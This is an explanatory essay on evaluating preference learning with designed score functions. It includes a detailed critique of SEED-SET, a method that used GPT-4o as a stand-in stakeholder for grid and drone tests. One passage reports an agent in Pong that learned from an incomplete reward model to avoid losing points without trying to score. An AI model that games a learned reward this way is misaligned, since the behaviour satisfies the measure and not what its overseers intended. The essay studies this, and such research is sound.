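# Handcrafted Score Functions as Ground Truth for Evaluating Preference Learning

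## Why preference learning has no answer key

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that builds models of what a person or group prefers. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes these models as acquired automatically from preferences that people state or reveal through their behaviour. Developers of language models use preference learning to train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and researchers have applied it to the allocation of donor hearts. In much of machine learning, a tester can compare the output with a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A person's preferences have no such answer to check against. Many researchers therefore write a preference themselves, as a scoring formula, and measure how well a method can recover the formula or produce results that score well on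 it.

Suppose a town needs a new bus timetable. The council is the stakeholder, the party whose preferences a system should serve. Each timetable is an option, which planners describe by an outcome vector, a list of the measured attributes they use to compare options. With two attributes, yearly cost in millions and average wait in minutes, timetable A might be (4, 12) and timetable B (5, 8). If one timetable were at least as good on both attributes and better on one, it would dominate the other, and nobody would need a model to choose between them. Here A is cheaper and B has the shorter wait, so somebody has to decide how much money it is worth spending to cut the average wait by a minute.

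The usual way to find out is a pairwise comparison, which means asking the council which of two options it prefers. In the model, the answers depend on each option's latent utility, an unobserved number that is higher for options the council likes better. In the simplest version, the utility is a weighted sum, U = −(k × cost) − (m × wait), where k is the value of saving a million and m is the value of saving a minute. Learning the preference then means estimating k and m from the answers.

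### Many preferences fit the same answers

Suppose the council picks A. Under the weighted sum, it must value a million more than four minutes of waiting (k > 4m). Ratios k/m of 5 and 50 both fit that answer, but they lead to different choices when the council considers timetable C, which costs 3 million and has a 22-minute wait. The council would still take A at a ratio of 5 but would switch to C at 50. More questions narrow the range of possible ratios but seldom reduce it to a single value. Hüllermeier and Słowiński report the same problem with UTA, a 1982 method that fits a value function to comparisons by linear programming and typically has more than one solution.

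Even a complete and error-free set of comparisons would only rank the options, without showing how much better one is than another. Three timetables with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same comparisons as three with utilities of 1, 2 and 300. But by settling for the second-best timetable, the council would lose 1 unit of utility in the first case and 298 in the second, and anyone judging the recommendation would want to know the size of that loss.

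Errors, oddly enough, help a little. People slip more often on close calls, so the frequency of slips carries some information about the size of the gap. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model for this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

The sensitivity β determines how closely the answers follow the utilities. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows without limit they become free of error, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that train software agents from preferences. Only the product of β and the utility gap enters the formula, so the better option has an 88% chance of being chosen whether the gap is 2 and β is 1 or the gap is 1 and β is 2. As a result, nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a council cares a great deal but answers carelessly, or cares less but answers carefully.

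The formula is itself a guess about how people err, and a different guess would yield different utilities from the same data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) amended it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters still make some mistakes however large the gap between the options is.

### Whether there is anything to recover

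All of this assumes that the council had a preference before anyone asked. Many psychological experiments cast doubt on that. In the best known, run in a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The first gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

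Choosing between two options and pricing them should produce the same ranking, but people sometimes choose one option and put a higher price on the other. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes from these reversals and much later work that people often construct a preference while answering. The economists Grether and Plott tried to eliminate the reversals with an experiment designed to address thirteen objections and possible artefacts, but they persisted. The reversals eventually disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those experiments may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned a new preference from the penalties.

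Recent data from AI training raise the same doubt. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people rated chatbot replies or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale. They used a program to find items of similar meaning rated by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. About 20% of these cases were inconsistent for the chatbot replies and 36% for the harmful requests. The second figure probably overstates the inconsistency. It rests on seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the ratings could be justified. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material reflected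 no preference. Because this sample included only inconsistent ratings, it provides little evidence of how often ratings in general reflect no preference.

Researchers in different fields disagree about how to interpret such findings. Work in preference learning mostly assumes that there are existing preferences to find. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe its goal as learning a presumed "ground truth", the process that generated the data. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) makes the same assumption when it defines preference elicitation as the "systematic retrieval" of preferences that are initially unknown.

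Multi-criteria decision aiding, a neighbouring field with roots in operations research, holds that a decision maker's preferences among the options do not exist in her mind beforehand. An analyst works with the decision maker, usually one person or a small known group, and the questions, the model and the provisional rankings help her form these preferences. If she changes her mind after seeing a ranking, the analyst counts that as progress, while a preference learner would treat it as noise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, arguing that a system that helps form preferences also helps produce the signals it will later optimize, so high satisfaction may only mean that it has shaped what people want.

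The evidence allows each camp to be right about some questions. Despite their paper's title, Ghafouri and colleagues think that many ratings rest on stable preferences, particularly where one reply is plainly better than another. They expect a genuine preference to hold over time, survive a change of wording and predict what the person does. If they are right, researchers have to check case by case whether there is a preference to recover. Few datasets allow even the simplest check, because researchers rarely ask the same person the same question twice.

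### What held-out choices can show

Without an answer key, researchers usually set aside some of a person's choices, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts. This is a real test that a model can fail.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows both the use and the limits of testing a learned utility function on held-out answers. In a user study, about 40 pairwise comparisons were enough to learn an accurate utility function over the outcomes of heart allocation. The researchers also used language models to build alternatives from participants' written explanations, but none predicted the held-out answers better than a plain linear utility, which is good evidence for the linear form. They then used the elicited utility to design an allocation policy, which achieved 95% of the best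 utility attainable with hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. Both percentages appear to be measured with the elicited utility itself. If so, they show that the policy serves the model of people's values well, but any errors in the model also affect the percentages.

The highest achievable held-out accuracy is unknown. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time gives the wrong answer in 5% of comparisons even when the choice is easy, so her true utility function would score no more than about 95%. A model that scores 85% might be close to perfect or well short of it. Accuracy also measures only whether the model orders the options correctly, so two models with equal accuracy can disagree widely about how much better one option is than another.

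Held-out accuracy also can't show whether a model has learned a preference or a habit of answering. A model fitted to the casino visitors' choices and another fitted to their prices could each predict held-out answers of its own kind very well, yet the two would recommend opposite bets for many of the visitors.

The most important gap for testing concerns options that nobody has judged. Held-out questions normally come from the same pool as the questions used for fitting, but many methods are meant to search through thousands of possibilities and recommend one that the stakeholder has never seen. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem with the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons gathered early in training, it captured only part of what mattered, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so it played endless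 volleys. The comparisons came from the game's own score, so human error did not cause the failure, and the researchers could use the same score to measure how bad the behaviour was.

### A preference written in advance

A designed score extends that convenience to problems with no built-in score. It is a deterministic function, written by the researcher, that gives every outcome a number, and the researcher treats it as the true preference during the test. For the buses it could be −(5 × cost) − wait, which gives timetable A −32, B −33 and C −37. The method under test has no access to the formula. It receives only answers that a program derives from it, such as "A over B", and recommends a timetable at the end. If someone now proposes timetable D, at 4.5 million with a nine-minute wait, the researcher can score it without consulting the council. D gets −31.5, the best of the four. A method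 that recommended C would then have a simple regret of 5.5, which is the gap in score between the best available option and the one it recommended.

A handcrafted score function can score any option, and it shows how much better one option is than another, which choices alone do not. It also settles by assumption the dispute over whether people form their preferences while answering questions, since the preference is fixed before the first question and no question can change it. A method that helps people make up their minds therefore gets no credit for doing so in this kind of evaluation.

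Handcrafted score functions can also label more comparisons than a panel of volunteers would. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used all pairs from sets of up to 324 recorded behaviours, or as many as 52,326 comparisons, and took the labels from reward functions supplied with the simulated tasks. Researchers have since written scores for settings as practical as a power grid, and simulated users are still common. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) tests a system that interviews investors, measuring its regret across a range of simulated personas.

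The use of handcrafted score functions as ground truth is older than most of machine learning. In multi-objective optimization, which looks for good trade-offs among conflicting goals, interactive methods show a decision maker some candidates, then use the reaction to search again. To compare two such methods, researchers need someone or something to act as the decision maker. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (1975), business students and managers took the role, planning production for a fictitious company. Other studies used a value function as an artificial decision maker. *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* (1993) did this in simulations to examine how well interactive methods withstand errors of judgement. In *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization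 Methods*, Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) counted 48 experiments: 30 with human decision makers, 15 with utility functions and three with more elaborate programs. But 18 of the 30 human experiments used only one person, in many cases the author. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004) objected to value functions because real decision makers, unlike simulated ones, often cannot or will not state one, and because supposing that one exists is already a strong assumption. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) warns that the choice of function can bias the comparison, but still uses one, which it calls a "golden value function". Human tests are still "expensive and difficult to reproduce", according to *ParetoChat* (2026), which has an AI agent play the decision maker under a value function hidden from it.

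In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, so the field's standard tasks already had reward functions that could serve as ground truth. Christiano and colleagues hid the reward from the agent and let it learn from comparisons of short clips, made either by human contractors or by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. In both cases, they used the hidden reward to score the result. On simulated robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, and on one task they did better. The researchers removed a penalty for large torques from the robot tasks' reward functions because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. They also acknowledged that their method would be useful in practice where no reward function exists. When they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, with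 900 comparisons in under an hour, they had no such function to score it with and could only show the video. Within a few years, using a program to make the comparisons had become routine. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark on scripted teachers, which answer from a known reward, because they had no access to a human's true reward function. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) calls synthetic data from such "oracle" rewards the standard approach.

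## A worked case: a power grid, a fire-fighting drone and a written score

When the same reward determines a scripted teacher's answers and scores the result, the answers and scores can disagree only through errors that the researchers add on purpose. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from a language model's choices and evaluates the results with a designed score. That score may not match the preference behind the choices, and the paper gives enough detail to partly check whether it does.

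SEED-SET, developed by six researchers at MIT and one at the defence company Saab, is a method for finding test cases. The tests check whether an autonomous system, such as software that plans a power grid, behaves in line with the values of the people it affects. Simulating every possible situation would take far too long, so SEED-SET selects situations a pair at a time and concentrates on those that matter most to a particular stakeholder.

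### How the method works

The main example uses two standard test networks, one with 5 buses and one with 30. Buses are the junctions where power lines, generators and customers meet. A scenario is a plan for adding small local power sources, such as solar inverters and batteries. On the 30-bus network, a plan consists of 40 numbers. Twenty record which sites get a source, and the other 20 limit each site's supply of reactive power, the kind that holds up voltage.

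A simulator calculates the voltages the plan would produce and returns an outcome vector with four entries. Fairness measures how even the voltage is across the network. Cost covers installation and reactive power. Priority measures how well the plan serves rural and under-served areas, and resilience measures how well voltages stay within safe limits during disturbances such as a line outage.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then takes the stakeholder's place. The researchers give it two outcome vectors, a description of the task and a criterion in plain English, and ask which outcome is better. Under the grid criterion, the plan with the higher priority wins, but if the two plans are within 0.5 of each other on priority, the cheaper one wins. Fairness and resilience don't count. The researchers chose a language model because experts are expensive and hard to find. In MIT News'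 *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, Parashar also said that people tire and become inconsistent after hundreds of comparisons.

Two linked Gaussian processes learn from these results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates a function from a limited number of measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate, small near the measured points and large far from them. One process uses the simulator's numbers to predict outcomes from scenarios. The other uses GPT-4o's choices to estimate a latent utility, h, for each outcome vector y. It assumes that

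P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 × λ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ determines how noisy the choices are. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. An exact Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, since the computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, n. The researchers used a variational approximation that summarises the data with m points, so the computation grows with n × m² instead.

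The search starts with ten random comparisons. After that, the method picks the pair of scenarios with the highest total of three terms:

information about outcomes + information about the preference + expected utility

Information about outcomes is high where the outcome model's predictions of the simulator's results are uncertain, and information about the preference is high where the utility model's predictions of GPT-4o's choice are uncertain. Expected utility is high where GPT-4o would probably pick the predicted outcomes. A search on expected utility alone could settle too early on the first good region it found, while a search on information alone would use much of its budget on scenarios of little interest to the stakeholder. The simulator runs the new pair, GPT-4o compares the results, and the researchers' program updates both models before the next round.

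The second example is a drone that fights fires in a semi-urban area. Each scenario sets the tree density and the positions of buildings such as a museum, a gas station and food courts. A scenario consists of 30 numbers, but according to the paper only nine affect the layout, and the rest are there to make the search harder. The drone flies a fixed circular path. For each building, its software decides whether to spray retardant or, if its observations are still inconclusive, to keep looking. The outcomes are damage from toxic retardant, damage from untreated fire, and a spread factor that rises as buildings get closer together.

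### The written scores

GPT-4o made choices but did not score outcomes numerically, so Parashar and colleagues wrote a linear score for each task to plot progress. They also wrote one for a third task, which tests route-planning software in a city with schools and busy pavements.

| Task | Criterion given to GPT-4o | Designed score |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Higher priority, or lower cost if priorities are within 0.5 | priority − 0.5 × cost |
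| Fire rescue | High chemical damage and high spread factor | chemical damage + spread factor |
| Routing | High route cost and long route | route cost + route length |

On the grid, one unit of priority is worth two units of cost. A plan that raises priority by 0.1 scores higher as long as it adds less than 0.2 to the cost.

In the fire task, a high score means that the drone has sprayed a lot of toxic retardant among closely spaced buildings, which no resident would want. In the prompt, a more difficult scenario is "more preferred", so the preference is for harder tests. The routing task works the same way. On the grid, by contrast, a high score means a plan the stakeholder would like. The team's explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, describes SEED-SET as finding the scenarios most likely to reveal ethical failures. That description fits the drone task well but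 the grid task less well, because a search for cheap plans with good rural coverage leads away from the plans that neglect rural areas.

The fire prompt is also less definite than the fire score, which adds chemical damage and the spread factor. If one layout has more chemical damage and the other has a higher spread factor, the prompt's criterion gives GPT-4o no way to weigh them. The prompt also equates difficulty with more damage, but its criterion leaves out damage from untreated fire.

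### Results against other methods

The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random seeds and plotted the average with a band of one standard deviation. The simplest baseline picked scenarios at random. Another, Single GP, used one Gaussian process to predict the preference directly from the scenario, without modelling the outcomes in between. Two more used a support vector machine, a program that looks for a boundary between two classes, here the pairs where the first scenario wins and the pairs where the second does. In SEED-SET, one of these drew a straight boundary and the other a curved one. Both came from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). That paper's version picks the pair nearest the boundary to ask about, where the answer is least certain.

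SEED-SET reached higher designed scores than all of these on both grids and in the fire task. Single GP beat random search on the 5-bus grid but failed on the 30-bus grid, which the researchers attributed to the jump to 40 dimensions. Both boundary methods failed on both grids. On routing, where the researchers compared only random search and Single GP, Single GP got stuck at a local optimum.

They also removed parts of the rule for choosing the next scenario. In the fire task, expected utility alone did better than the two information terms together, and all three did best. On the 5-bus grid, they tried four variants of a method from *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), which separates learning the preference from running new experiments. The variant closest to SEED-SET, which also refitted both of its models after every step, levelled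 off at a lower score than SEED-SET.

These rankings all depend on the designed scores, and so does the headline claim that SEED-SET generates up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the baselines. The explainer defines an optimal case as one in the top tenth of the preference score. MIT News reported "more than twice as many", which makes the figure a minimum rather than an upper limit.

The other headline figure, a 1.25-fold improvement in coverage, does not depend on the preference score. The researchers measured coverage by adding up the standard deviations of the scenarios each method tried, which roughly indicates how thoroughly the method searched. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, but if half the points are at 0 and half at 1, it is 0.5. A method can therefore score higher than random sampling on coverage by trying mostly extreme values.

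The curved-boundary baseline needs a utility function to steer its search, and Parashar and colleagues gave it the designed score itself. A setting controls how far the method explores instead of simply maximizing that function. They found that it optimized quickly and efficiently at zero, but the published comparison uses 0.3, where it did badly. They explain that the method was built to predict choices accurately rather than to generate test cases, and that it handles noise poorly. Even if that is right, this baseline's results reveal little about preference learning, because the method was given the preferences instead of having to learn them. The run at zero would have been more useful as a reference line, showing how high a method could score if given the formula from the start.

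### Three possible targets

A high score could mean that SEED-SET found scenarios that fit the criterion in the prompt, scenarios that GPT-4o would choose, or scenarios that real regulators and residents would choose. These three kinds of scenario can differ, because GPT-4o might misapply the criterion and the criterion might misdescribe what a community wants.

This problem hardly arises when a written function also generates the answers. Keswani and colleagues mostly simulated people with random linear weights, then checked whether each method recovered those weights and predicted the resulting answers. The simulated decision makers in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* followed written utilities and picked the worse option 10% of the time. In both cases, the function used to score the methods was correct by construction, whereas the one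 in SEED-SET is an approximation that the researchers had to check.

For the grid, they did so with TrueSkill, a video game rating system that estimates each player's skill from wins and losses. They sampled scenarios from a single run, treated each as a player, and had GPT-4o judge a match between every pair. If the method was learning what GPT-4o preferred, later scenarios should have earned higher ratings. The ratings did rise, and the researchers report that the trends "roughly match" those in the designed score on both grids.

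This check is sensible because it does not assume any formula for GPT-4o's preferences. However, each set of ratings comes from matches within one run, so the researchers warn that ratings are not directly comparable across seeds or baselines. A rating of 30 in a SEED-SET run and 25 in a Single GP run would not show that SEED-SET had found better scenarios. The check can support the claim that scores and ratings rise together, but the ranking of the methods still depends on the designed score. GPT-4o also supplied the training choices and judged the matches, so any misreading of the criterion would appear in both.

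A more direct check would count how often GPT-4o picked the outcome with the higher designed score. The TrueSkill matches contain the data for this count, but the paper does not report it. An agreement rate of 95% would justify much more confidence in the score than 70% would, and the curves could roughly match at either rate.

In the fire task, the researchers also tried five temperatures (which control how random the language model's output is), three wordings of the prompt, and two other OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. Over the last ten rounds, the average designed score was 5.23 with the original settings, 5.40 across temperatures, 5.26 across prompts and 5.37 across models. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.58.

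The search ended with similar scores each time, and Parashar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to changes in the evaluator. But they marked every version with the same designed score, and similar averages need not mean that the models made the same choices. Two models could disagree on many close calls and still steer the search towards layouts with plenty of chemical damage and tightly packed buildings. The fire criterion makes this fairly easy, since the score rises with both attributes and has no threshold. The researchers did not repeat the test on the grid, where the criterion is more complicated.

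Some of the best evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow the criterion comes from changing what the stakeholders care about, without using the score. When the researchers replaced a stakeholder who cared mainly about priority with one who cared mainly about cost, the best scenario on the 30-bus grid shifted from high priority and high cost to low priority and low cost. They then asked GPT-4o to find a fair compromise among a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator, which they present as a preference too complex for a handcrafted score. When the utility operator cared only about resilience, rather than resilience and cost, the last 40 scenarios had higher cost and higher priority. This change is in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o balanced the four interests, and all four stakeholders were descriptions in a prompt.

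### The comparison with human data

The only human data in the paper come from TravelMode, a dataset on how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne. The researchers showed GPT-4o the details of 12 randomly chosen travellers, then asked it which of two simulated profiles was more likely to prefer flying. They compared the profiles it picked with the real air travellers in the dataset.

| Attribute | Real mean | Sampled mean |
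|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 |
| General cost | 113.6 | 152.7 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Travel time and party size were close to their real values. The average wait was almost twice the real one, which the researchers attribute to a simulator that produced long waits too often. They also list income among the attributes that matched best, but its sampled mean is 52% too high, a larger percentage error than for either measure of cost. They attribute the income error to the simulator as well.

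If they are right about the simulator, the comparison is little evidence about GPT-4o either way. A model with perfect judgement would still pick profiles with long waits if the simulator produced few others. Comparing averages also doesn't test whether a stand-in makes the same choice as the person it represents, which matters most. The researchers could have tested this on the choices of travellers left out of the prompt. In their conference slides, Parashar and colleagues list "learning travel preferences from human data" among the applications, which overstates what a comparison of six averages can show.

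Nobody has yet tested SEED-SET's grid or fire results against the preferences of people with a stake in them. The paper's ethics statement says that the work involved no research with human subjects, and MIT News reports that the team will need a user study to see whether the scenarios help with real decisions. The method also assumes that a stakeholder's underlying preference stays fixed, which may not hold for the people in such a study. In a kidney allocation study cited by Keswani and colleagues, participants departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons.

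### Where the score and the prompt disagree

For the grid, the designed score and the criterion conflict before GPT-4o answers anything. The four plans below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

| Plan | Priority | Cost | Designed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 2.9 | −0.85 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

A and C are 0.4 apart on priority, which is within the threshold, so under the prompt's rule C wins because its cost is slightly lower, but A has the higher score. A and D are 0.8 apart, which exceeds the threshold, so A wins on priority, but D has the higher score. Changing the weight on cost can't fix both disagreements, because A scores above D only if the weight is below 0.4, and C scores above A only if the weight is above 4.

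A more elaborate formula would not help either, because no score function can reproduce all three choices among plans A, B and D. A and B are within 0.5 on priority, so the cheaper plan, B, beats A. B and D are also within 0.5, so D beats B. But A and D are more than 0.5 apart, so A beats D. A score function s would therefore need s(A) > s(D) > s(B) > s(A), which is impossible. The designed score gets two of the three choices right but wrongly ranks D above A.

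The psychologist Amos Tversky called rules like this lexicographic semiorders in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), and showed that some people's choices between gambles formed the same kind of cycle. They chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were almost equal, and the better chance when the chances differed a lot. A person might therefore plausibly choose by such a rule, even though no score can represent it.

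SEED-SET's preference model also gives each outcome a single utility, so it can't represent the rule's cycle however many comparisons it receives. Allowing for noise doesn't help. The model gives B a better than even chance against A only if B has the higher utility, so it must give at least one of the three choices a predicted probability of a half or less. TrueSkill ratings wouldn't show the cycle either, because A, B and D would each win one match and lose one and so end up with roughly equal ratings. Simple regret would also be meaningless, since each of the three plans loses to another and none is the best.

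How often this matters depends on the range of outcomes in the real experiments. If all the plans the method considered were within 0.5 of each other on priority, the cheaper plan would always win. If most plans were much further apart, priority would decide nearly every comparison, and a score with a small enough weight on cost would usually agree with the rule. The paper's appendix describes priority as the share of power delivered to high-priority buses, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. If plans were spread evenly over that scale, cost would decide three quarters of the comparisons, even though it is the secondary concern. But the paper does not give the range, and the researchers may have rescaled the numbers before giving them to GPT-4o.

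It is also unclear how literally GPT-4o applied the threshold. Parashar and colleagues' slides simplify the criterion to low cost and high priority coverage, with no threshold, and the designed score is a reasonable version of that. If GPT-4o treated the 0.5 as loose guidance, its choices may have been closer to the score than to the rule in its prompt. The TrueSkill matches could help to settle this too, because they compared every sampled plan with every other. The researchers could count how often GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle among each set of three plans.

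## Choosing the attributes, weights and shape of a score

To write a score such as priority − 0.5 × cost, a researcher has to choose the attributes, the units and weight of each, and a rule for combining them. Any of these choices can change which option scores best, and therefore which method does best in a test.

### Which attributes count

An outcome vector often lists more attributes than the score uses. For example, SEED-SET's grid score leaves out fairness and resilience. Leaving an attribute out gives it a weight of zero, which is a strong assumption because it means that no gain in fairness, however large, would justify even the smallest rise in cost. The method still receives the fairness figures, so it has to learn from the answers that they don't matter.

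Sometimes an attribute affects the answers but is missing from the method's data. Suppose the council cares how late the buses run, but the planners record only cost and waiting time. Timetable F costs more than A and has a longer wait, but its last bus leaves at midnight, so the council picks F. No positive weights on cost and wait can explain that choice, so a method that uses only those two attributes has to treat it as a mistake.

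Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, call an attribute a hidden objective when the decision maker cares about it but the search does not optimize it. An irrelevant objective has no effect on the decision maker's utility. In one of their examples, a program plans school lunches by cost, nutrition and variety. It combines repeats of all food groups into one variety figure, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who minds repeated fish but not repeated bread.

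They tested a remedy on benchmark problems with 4, 10 or 20 attributes, using scores that depended on only two of them. At intervals, the simulated decision maker ranked five options, and the method then optimized the attributes that most closely tracked the ranking. For three of the four scores they tried on one 10-attribute problem, this did almost as well as a search that had the true score from the start. It made almost no difference on the 4- and 20-attribute versions of the same problem.

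The main effect of irrelevant attributes was wasted computation. When the search optimized all 20 attributes, only a tenth of its calculations concerned the two relevant ones, and dropping attributes that seemed irrelevant cut the calculations by up to 80%. But the method sometimes dropped relevant ones too. Once the search had brought a relevant attribute to nearly the same value in every option, that attribute no longer correlated with the ranking, and it could not be distinguished from an attribute with no weight using the answers alone.

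Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, added decision makers who change their minds. They paired a relevant attribute z₁ with an irrelevant one z₂ and, partway through the questions, changed the values that went into the score:

new z₁ = (1 − γ) × z₁ + γ × z₂

and likewise for z₂. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 the two attributes swap roles. In both studies, the method could detect a hidden attribute only because the researchers had put it on a list of candidates. If nobody has thought to measure something, it can't enter the score either, and the test gives no hint of what its absence costs.

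### Scales and weights

A weight means little without the unit of its attribute. The earlier score for the bus timetables, −(5 × cost) − wait, takes cost in millions and wait in minutes, and it ranks the timetables D, A, B, C. If someone records the wait in hours and keeps the same weights, a million becomes worth 300 minutes of waiting instead of five. The ranking becomes C, A, D, B, the same as ranking by cost alone.

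Researchers usually guard against this by rescaling each attribute to a common range. For attributes where less is better, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, use

scaled value = (value − ideal) / (nadir − ideal)

where the ideal is the attribute's best value among the non-dominated options and the nadir is its worst. The units then cancel out, but the trade-off now depends on which options happen to exist. Timetables A to D cost between 3 and 5 million and have waits of 8 to 22 minutes. With equal weights on the scaled attributes, a million is worth seven minutes, and A scores best. Now suppose the planners add timetable E, which costs 9 million and has a four-minute wait. The ranges widen to 6 million and 18 minutes, so a million is worth only three minutes. D now scores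 best, and A drops to third, behind B. E itself ties for last place, yet adding it has changed the winner.

*ParetoChat* lists scales and units among the reasons decision makers find weights hard to interpret, even when they are willing to state them. In a simulation, no decision maker supplies the weights, and researchers often choose them to make the test informative. For their Chebyshev score (explained below), Shavarani and colleagues set the weights by trial and error so that the best option lay as far as possible from the extremes, where one attribute is excellent at the expense of the rest. A method that simply picked an extreme option would then do badly. Weights chosen this way suit the benchmark, but they are not evidence of how anyone would trade off the attributes.

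### How the attributes combine

The rule for combining attributes determines how much a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, known in the literature as compensation. In the formulas below, y₁ and y₂ are two attributes scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and w₁ and w₂ are positive weights that add up to 1.

The weighted sum allows full compensation:

score = w₁ × y₁ + w₂ × y₂

A gain on one attribute offsets a loss on the other at the same rate everywhere, however bad the weaker attribute already is.

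The weighted Chebyshev distance allows none. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point, here (1, 1), and counts only the largest weighted shortfall:

distance = max(w₁ × (1 − y₁), w₂ × (1 − y₂))

Lower scores are better. Improving an attribute that doesn't have the largest shortfall doesn't change the score, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) tie under equal weights, even though (0.5, 0.9) is preferable. Researchers often add a small weighted-sum term to the score to break such ties.

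The multiplicative form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, lies in between:

score = y₁^w₁ × y₂^w₂

Attributes here compensate for each other proportionally. With equal weights, doubling one attribute makes up for halving another. The lower an attribute falls, the larger the gain needed to offset a further loss, and an attribute at zero makes the whole score zero.

Consider three options with equal weights:

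| Option | Attributes | Weighted sum | Chebyshev distance (lower is better) | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.550 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| R | (0.3, 0.75) | 0.525 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The weighted sum ranks them P, R, Q, while the other two rank them Q, R, P. If a researcher wrote "equal weights" without giving the formula, readers could not tell which option is best and which is worst.

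No positive weights put Q first under a weighted sum, even though neither P nor R dominates it. Q beats P only if w₂ is more than 1.33 times w₁, and it beats R only if w₂ is less than 0.8 times w₁. Specialists call options like Q unsupported, and *ParetoChat* notes that weighted sums generally find only supported ones. *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism of methods that learn a linear preference, which have trouble when the decision maker's favourite lies where the set of best trade-offs curves inwards. If the designed score is linear too, an option like Q is never the right answer, so the test can't expose this weakness.

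The multiplicative form is sensitive to each attribute's zero point rather than its units. Changing the units multiplies every option's score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking alone, but moving the zero point can change the ranking. Adding 1 to every attribute in the table changes the multiplicative ranking to P, R, Q, the same as the weighted sum. The form therefore suits attributes with a natural zero, such as the number of passengers carried, better than attributes rescaled from worst to best.

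All three rules treat attributes smoothly or look only at the worst one. People often judge by a target instead, and care a great deal whether a result reaches it. Theodor Stewart, an operations researcher, built simulated decision makers of this kind in the 1990s. His function draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference level. It first converts each attribute y to a value v, using a reference level τ:

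v(y) = λ × (e^(αy) − 1) / (e^(ατ) − 1), for y up to τ

v(y) = λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − e^(−β(y − τ))) / (1 − e^(−β(1 − τ))), for y above τ

The score is the weighted sum of these values. λ is the value of exactly reaching the reference level, and α and β determine how sharply the curve bends on either side. The curve is S-shaped, getting steeper up to the reference level and flatter beyond it. A small gain is worth most near the reference level and much less far from it, so how much compensation the score allows depends on where the option lies.

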